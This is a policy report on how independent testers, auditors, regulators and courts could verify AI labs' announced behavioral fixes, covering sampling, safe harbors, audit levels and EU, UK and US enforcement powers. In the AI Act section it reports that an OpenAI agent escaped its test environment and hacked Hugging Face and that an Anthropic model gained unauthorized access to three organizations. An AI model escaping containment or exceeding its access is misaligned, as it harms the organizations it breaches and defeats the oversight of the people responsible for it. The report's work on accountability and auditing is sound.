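The noise reduces the tester's accuracy only slightly. If a fix cuts bad answers from 25 to 9 in samples of 1,230 conversations, the difference of 16 has a standard error of about 5.8 from chance alone, and the noise raises it to 6.1. But the method would be useless for a small group with only two or three bad answers.

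The tester still has to trust the lab to draw the samples honestly and find the relevant conversations. An independent intermediary could do both instead of the lab. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent in which the University of Michigan was the trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Someone would also have to read some conversations to check the grader. Removing names wouldn't be enough to protect people who had described a crisis in detail, so only a few people should read the conversations, under supervision, and preferably only those whose users have agreed to have them read.

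### Inspecting the lab's records

Deployment records can show when the lab released a change, to which accounts, and whether it later withdrew it. An inspector who also has the weights and configuration can check whether they match the version the lab tested. None of this shows that the behavior declined, because a lab can correctly deploy a fix that doesn't work.

White-box access helps answer the narrower question of whether training removed a behavior or only suppressed it. An auditor could retrain a copy of the fixed model on a small amount of unrelated text and see whether the behavior returned. If it returned easily, a later update might bring it back too.

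For most announced fixes, the lab's documents would probably be more useful than its weights. An auditor with OpenAI's internal report on the 65% figure could find the missing starting rate, margin of error and grading method in an afternoon, then regrade a sample to check the figure. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include leading labs, acknowledges that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle problems, such as biased scoring or mistakes in how the tests were run.

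Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a model was trained and deployed. They describe an exception in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

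The risks are also greatest here. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which companies with trade secrets fear. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as having auditors work in the company's offices or on monitored computers. Secure hardware could also hide the auditor's prompts from the lab and the lab's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

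### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence the results deserve. The costs are their rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What it would add to a check of a fix | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off | Already |
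| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of the lab's own tests, and evidence that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

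Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) noted that Level 1 resembles the outside evaluations labs already use. At this level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. They could measure whether a new version flattered users less than an old one, but would largely have to take the lab's word that users were getting the new one.

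Level 2 closes much of that gap. Auditors would record statistical signatures of the model they examined and look for the same signatures in the public service, much as the change detectors do. They would also rerun some of the lab's internal tests, which could reveal that it had published only its best results. They would still have to assume that the lab was not deceiving them. That seems reasonable for most announced fixes, where carelessness and overly optimistic measurement are more likely than fraud.

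An audit that takes months can't keep up with a product that changes every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

Because of the cost, a lab is also unlikely to commission a separate audit for every fix. A standing auditor who already had access could check each one for much less. Brundage and colleagues say audits should cover risks including emotional dependence, AI-related psychosis and self-harm. But assessments that use private information have concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, so the problems behind many announced fixes have received less of this scrutiny.

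### Permission to test

A tester who can access a system may not have permission to test it. In their Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these could plausibly cover benchmarking too.

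Counting these two kinds of clause equally in the total of six probably overstates the risk to a university or charity. In the one case of enforcement that Abraham and Bucknall describe, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for a direct competitor, OpenAI, in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But a nonprofit can't be sure how a company will interpret a vague clause after a damaging report.

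Content rules are a more immediate problem. To find out whether Grok still undresses people in photographs, a tester has to ask it to, and usage policies forbid that kind of request. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended the accounts of researchers doing public-interest work, though they withheld most details to protect the researchers. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. A ban can ruin a before-and-after test even if the company later reverses it, because the tester may miss the days just after the fix.

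### Safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, would offer an appeals process, and would restore accounts suspended by mistake. The protection would cover research into any behavior that the usage policy prohibits. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

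The most important parts of the design for checking a fix are that the lab would not be the sole judge of good faith and could not limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt it. Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers, which would keep the lab from picking only friendly ones. Each institution would give its researchers access under its own API keys and answer for any misuse, so the lab would not have to vet every applicant.

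The main objection to protecting researchers is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would be decided afterwards, based on what someone did, so misuse would remain punishable. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law. Generating some images is illegal whatever the purpose, which limits how far outsiders can test a fix for sexualized images of children.

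The 90-day rule comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw early helps attackers. It works less well for fixes to a chatbot's behavior. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.1 Instant 40 days after its October 2025 update, so a tester who waited 90 days would have reported on a model that had already been replaced. Testers could publish the failure rate immediately and withhold only prompts that would help someone cause harm.

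Labs have adopted parts of this proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne runs a platform that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. In January 2026, it introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to grant limited exemptions from their terms. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in its announcement but did not name any lab that had adopted the safe harbor. The promise covers only the adopting company's own systems, so it might not protect someone who tested a lab's model through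 another company's service.

Rules written for security research, such as Anthropic's disclosure policy, are poorly suited to checking behavioral fixes. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One bad answer is enough to prove that a chatbot can fail, but measuring whether failures have declined may take hundreds of prompts designed to produce them.

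Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbor for benchmarking instead of leaving companies to offer one. To qualify, researchers would have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Researchers checking a fix should give that notice after the test, because earlier notice would give the lab time to prepare.

### Researchers whom the labs invite

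Some labs give selected outsiders more access than the public. OpenAI runs a network of outside experts who look for flaws in its models, and researchers can apply to a separate program on AI safety and misuse. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions the network's projects and decides who works on them, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. That may be enough time to find a new problem, but not to follow a fix for six months.

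Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that access programs often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. They also had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances. That impression came from informal conversations among researchers, so it is weak evidence of favoritism. But it shows why an invitation is a poor substitute for a right to test. A researcher who wants to dispute a lab's announcement needs access even if the lab would rather give it to someone else.

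### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access than other outsiders, including to models' written reasoning and internal documents. According to CyberScoop, the two companies said that government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and methods of attack. The institutes have reported flaws to the companies, then tested the systems again after the companies changed their safeguards.

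This is the closest existing arrangement to an independent check of a fix. The people who found the flaw know how to reproduce it, which gives them a baseline, and they can try variations the company didn't patch. Staff with security clearances can handle details that would be dangerous to publish.

But the public learns only part of what they find. Brundage and colleagues describe government reporting as limited, although the UK institute publishes more than most. The work also depends on the companies' cooperation unless a regulator or court can compel them to provide evidence. Re-testing a security flaw usually means checking whether an attack still works, but checking a flattery fix requires measuring how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

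Outside testers also have limited capacity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of the most advanced AI. They report that the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR has between 21 and 50 employees.

### The labs' objections

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can build confidence in a lab's safety claims but can't replace internal ones. It argues that a lab's own staff know the system best and that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure work. Repeating a lab's tests takes time and computing power, and may require a nearly identical version of the model. Some tests depend on trade secrets or equipment that the lab can't safely share.

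These objections apply most strongly to handing over weights, and much less to kinds of access that are easier to provide. OpenAI could publish the starting rate and margin of error behind its 65% figure without revealing anything about how it trains models. Keeping an old version available for a week or releasing two noisy counts would also expose few secrets. Insiders do know the system best, but OpenAI's insiders approved the flattering GPT-4o, and Anthropic's at first couldn't reproduce the problems users had found in Claude Code.

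Qualified assessors are scarce partly because people can't gain experience with evidence they never see. The shortage is still a reason to start with a few well-protected audits, because a careless auditor who leaked a model's weights could do more damage than the behavior the lab set out to fix.

### When the lab pays or chooses

An auditor paid by the lab may worry about losing the next contract. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues use this case to argue that AI auditors should not sell other services to the companies they audit, and that lead auditors should not own shares in them.

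In financial auditing, a client is often considered a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15% of the auditor's fees. There are so few leading AI labs that an auditor could hardly meet this standard. If it worked only for five labs and earned the same from each, each would provide 20% of its income.

An unpaid evaluator who needs early access to the next model has a reason to soften a bad report, as a paid one does. Contracts can reduce this pressure by letting evaluators choose their own methods and publish without the lab's approval. Publishing the contract terms would let readers see whether the lab could have blocked a finding.

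Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers want to know the risk of what they insure, but they may care little about a behavior that rarely leads to a claim, such as flattery. Brundage has an interest in the outcome. He left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and several of his co-authors work for organizations that run evaluations.

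Even an honest auditor can give a misleading picture if the lab chooses which fixes to submit. Suppose a lab announces ten fixes in a year, six of which work, and asks for audits of the four it is surest about. All four might pass, and the public would see a perfect record. If an independent body chose four of the ten at random, the chance that all four worked would be only about 7%.

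## What can regulators and courts compel a lab to show?

A regulator with the right legal power can choose which fix to check, demand the lab's internal test results and fine the lab for withholding them. The table lists the main powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as of early December 2026.

| Law | What it can make a company provide | Who is covered | Does it reach a fix made after release? | Use so far |
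|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers and access to the model for testing | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, for the model and the risks the Act covers | Requests for information since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessments, audits and data for researchers | Very large platforms and search engines, including X and ChatGPT | Yes, within the designated service | Grok investigation open; ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |
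| UK Online Safety Act | Binding answers, and tests that the regulator can watch | Services for sharing content, searching or publishing pornography | Only for content the Act covers | Grok investigation open since January 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Documents and testimony | Most companies that sell to US consumers | Yes, if the practice or the claim about the fix is unfair or deceptive | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
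| California SB 53 | Published safety plans and reports | Developers of the largest models | Only for catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Published crisis protocols and yearly referral counts | Operators of companion chatbots | Only partly | First yearly reports due from July 2027 |

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could also require providers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

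For an evaluation, the Act lets the Commission demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It could therefore ask a lab for the old and new versions of a model and run the same prompts on both. So far, the publicly known uses of these powers are requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent the first ones on August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and reports that they went to more than 30 companies.

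The AI Office has come closest to checking a fix after two security incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. By late November, the Commission had asked for more details, including how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

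A lab's answer to that question is still its own description of its fix. Lying is risky because the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading information, but an honest lab can also be wrong about whether a fix works. Uuk summarizes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, which argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify evaluation results.

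Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in 2025. Signatories promise to update a model's documentation when the model changes and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. Signatories with the most powerful models also promise to give independent evaluators access, including after release. These promises would help someone reconstruct what a lab knew about an old version. However, the Code's safety chapter focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A fix for flattery might count as reducing manipulation, but a fix for bad advice about blood tests probably wouldn't fall under any of these risks.

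The Commission's cases may also last longer than the models they concern. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. By then a lab would have long since replaced both the faulty version and the fixed one. Unless the Commission acts early in a case to test both versions or order the lab to preserve them, it will have to rely on the lab's records.

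### Which chatbots the Digital Services Act covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

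It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says they apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. But *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". If the duties cover only answers that use web search, they would miss most conversations about suicide or delusions. If they cover the whole service, OpenAI would have to assess risks such as emotional reliance and let an auditor examine what it did about them.

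A chatbot can also fall under the Act because it is part of a large platform, as Grok is part of X, but the company may still leave it out of its risk reports. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. A regulator that relied on these reports for a baseline would have had no official record of Grok's behavior before the scandal.

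The Act's audits share a weakness with voluntary ones, which is that the company chooses its own auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that the rules are meant to limit the resulting pressure on auditors by requiring independence, expertise and rotation of audit firms.

The Act also gives "vetted researchers", who are approved by a national regulator, a right to request a company's internal data. They could ask, for example, how many conversations about self-harm were given a crisis line in the week before a fix and the week after. The request must concern a systemic risk in the EU, and the regulator decides whether the project qualifies. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) points out that the UK's Online Safety Act created no equivalent right when it passed.

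### Does the supplied data match what users see?

Social media companies already give researchers data under the DSA, but that data has so far had gaps, which could also limit efforts to check a chatbot this way. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used one test account each on Instagram and TikTok to collect more than 4,000 recommended posts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They then looked for the same posts through the companies' research APIs and could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three quarters of the TikTok posts.

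For the available posts, the APIs supplied 42% of Instagram's data fields and 17% of TikTok's. The missing fields seemed to include labels for AI-generated content and signs that the platform had limited a post's spread. Researchers would need these to check whether a promised safeguard was operating.

The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the limit to 100 in November 2025, and the new limit would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts. The percentages for data fields are also rough, because they count every field equally and the Instagram percentage comes from a single post.

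Missing posts are a more lasting problem, and they don't disappear at random. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the TikTok posts again on March 4, 2025, 54% of the political ones were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If a lab gave researchers old conversations after deleting many of the worst ones, the product would look safer before the fix than it was, and the fix would seem less effective. If the worst conversations from after the fix were missing, the fix would seem more effective than it was.

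Researchers could check a lab's data in the same way. Before requesting the data, they would hold a few hundred conversations from test accounts, then see how many were in the set from which the lab drew its samples. If half were missing, the lab's counts would be incomplete, and if the conversations with bad answers were missing more often than the rest, the counts would also be biased.

The Commission has enforced the access rules. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for violations that included obstructing researchers, and made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Someone will still have to check whether X carries out the plan.

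### Did any authority test Grok's curbs?

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, 2026. When X announced its restrictions on Grok, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. It sent X legally binding requests for information and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking the Online Safety Act.

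Ofcom's investigation can't cover all of Grok. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that the Act covers content that users share with each other, search results and pornography. The Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether the separate Grok app, where reporters had kept getting sexualized images, was creating illegal ones. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened its own investigation of X and xAI, in part to examine whether they had built safeguards against harmful images.

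According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, the case was still open and Ofcom had made no finding. During the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that, under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could get past X's age checks and see pornography. X changed the checks immediately, and Ofcom then set aside its inquiry into X's protections for children to focus on illegal content. Ofcom reported that X now restricted the pornography consistently, but did not explain how it had confirmed this.

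The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require a company to run a test or demonstration while Ofcom's staff watch remotely, and to pay for a report by an outside expert. Ofcom could have observed a test of Grok this way, but its public updates on Grok mention information requests and no such test.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on January 26 and promised to "carefully assess" the changes to Grok, according to the Irish Examiner. Vergnolle was still treating the case as undecided on December 3. Neither the Commission nor Ofcom has published a test of the curbs, so most of the public evidence on whether they worked still comes from independent researchers and journalists, including Reuters, which ran two rounds of prompts. The authorities may have run tests they can't yet disclose, because they have to let X respond before they decide.

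Investigators also need to ask for evidence that harm has fallen, because a company can improve its procedures without reducing the harm much. In a separate arrangement, X sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about hate and terror content. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that the first one showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal content.

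New laws give regulators more reason to act but also restrict testers. Since February 6, it has been illegal in the UK to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of a person without their consent. A UK tester checking Grok should therefore use photographs of colleagues who have agreed to the test, even if the prompts describe them as unwilling. In the EU, a ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts it will help much unless the Commission vigorously enforces the rules it already had.

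### Deceptive claims in the United States

The US has no general law that requires a lab to prove its fixes work. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and an announced fix is a claim made to consumers. If the claim is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices, it can be illegal even if no law required the fix.

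The FTC's long-standing policy requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. If a lab advertises that it has cut bad answers by 65%, the FTC can demand the test results, the starting rate and the grading method. In 2025, it took action over a comparable figure from Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

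The FTC can also question companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they measured, tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had since subpoenaed both labs over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

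These demands could produce better evidence about a fix than any outside test, but the FTC usually keeps the documents it obtains confidential unless it brings a case. It also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Its main remedy is an order, and the company can be fined if it later violates that order. The law professor Wayne Unger told Reuters that xAI could face FTC action over Grok but that states were more likely to act.

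### State laws and a bill in Congress

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so its ban on false statements would not cover a false claim about fixing flattery.

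California's SB 243 deals more directly with the behavior most announced fixes target. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for handling suicidal users. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Some general-purpose chatbots may count as companions, depending on how courts read the definition.

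The yearly count of referrals won't show on its own whether a safeguard improved. Suppose a chatbot made 30,000 referrals in one year and 20,000 in the next. It might have missed more people in crisis, stopped referring people who were not in crisis, or lost users. A useful report would also include the number of relevant conversations and the share in which a referral was appropriate.

U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Penalties that large could persuade a lab to hand over its records, but to check them, the board would need the authority and staff to run its own tests.

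### What a court can order

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge settles disputes about what they must hand over. That evidence can include real user conversations, which labs have been least willing to share. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy.

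Samples of that size from before and after a fix would be more than enough to measure even very rare failures. The publishers' sample can't be used this way, because its conversations predate the best-known fixes and the court restricted who could see them. But the order shows that a court can require a lab to turn over conversations in bulk when a case depends on them.

A court can also supervise a correction for years. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta over the system that decides which users see housing advertisements, alleging that it discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta agreed to settle the case by building a new system. The agreement had several parts that a check of a chatbot fix could copy:

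- **A defined measure:** the gap between the people who were eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it. If women were 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of the actual one, the gap would be about 8 percentage points.
- **A target and a deadline:** by the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than 10% for sex on 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity on 81.0% of them.
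- **An outside reviewer:** a consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked whether Meta was meeting the targets.
- **Compulsory access:** Meta had to give the reviewer the information needed for this, and the court could settle disputes about what to disclose.
- **Continued supervision:** the court's oversight lasted until June 2026.

With terms like these, the company can't change the measure after seeing the results, and the reviewer doesn't have to infer what happens to everyone else from a few test accounts.

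A company can still meet the agreed target without giving people what they need. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana and colleagues ran their own ads and found that Meta's new system narrowed the gaps between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget showed a housing ad to fewer people. The settlement allowed this because its target was the difference between groups, not the number of people who saw the ads. An agreement about a chatbot's harmful answers would similarly need a second target for unnecessary refusals.

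A case about a flattery fix would also need a legal basis. The Justice Department could sue Meta because US law prohibits housing discrimination. No comparable law prohibits a chatbot from flattering people, so the case would probably have to argue that the lab's claims or conduct were deceptive or unfair.

### When should a lab have to disclose a change?

These laws are easiest to use when the authorities know that a product has changed. Abraham and Bucknall point out that existing rules often require new documentation or tests after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't define either word. They propose three triggers, each with different duties.

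| Trigger | Examples of what would set it off | What the lab would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, router, tools or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

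The component trigger would help someone checking a fix the most, because most existing duties concern the model, while many fixes change other parts of the product. Under it, OpenAI would have had to disclose its Sunday edit to GPT-4o's system prompt. The flattery itself might have set off the drift trigger, since the update changed the model's tone in many ordinary conversations. It might not have set off the capability trigger, because the model could have become much more flattering without changing how often it refused dangerous requests.

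A successful fix could set off the capability trigger too. If a lab cut harmful answers by 65%, refusals on the safety test would probably change significantly, and the lab would have to evaluate the new version in full. That evaluation would give outsiders evidence that the announced fix worked. But if the lab had to finish it before release, users would keep getting the harmful version until then. A sensible rule would let labs ship urgent fixes and rollbacks immediately and publish the evaluation afterwards.

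The main objection to thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge, is that labs may optimize for the tests that determine whether a threshold has been crossed. A lab could keep a model's answers to the reference prompts steady while its answers to other prompts changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

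A lab could also stay under the threshold by changing its model in small steps. Suppose the rules require a new evaluation when an update raises the rate of harmful answers by 5 percentage points. Four updates that each add 4 points would take the rate from 10% to 26% without requiring one. To prevent this, the rules should require comparing each version with the last one the lab evaluated in full, so that the second update would cross the threshold.

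The component trigger is harder to game in this way because it depends on whether the lab changed something, not on a test score. But labs change their systems constantly, so an important edit could be hard to find in a log with hundreds of trivial ones. The lab would also decide what to enter, so a regulator would need to compare the log with the lab's internal deployment records from time to time. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because of the cost and the loss of flexibility, but note that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and retesting products.
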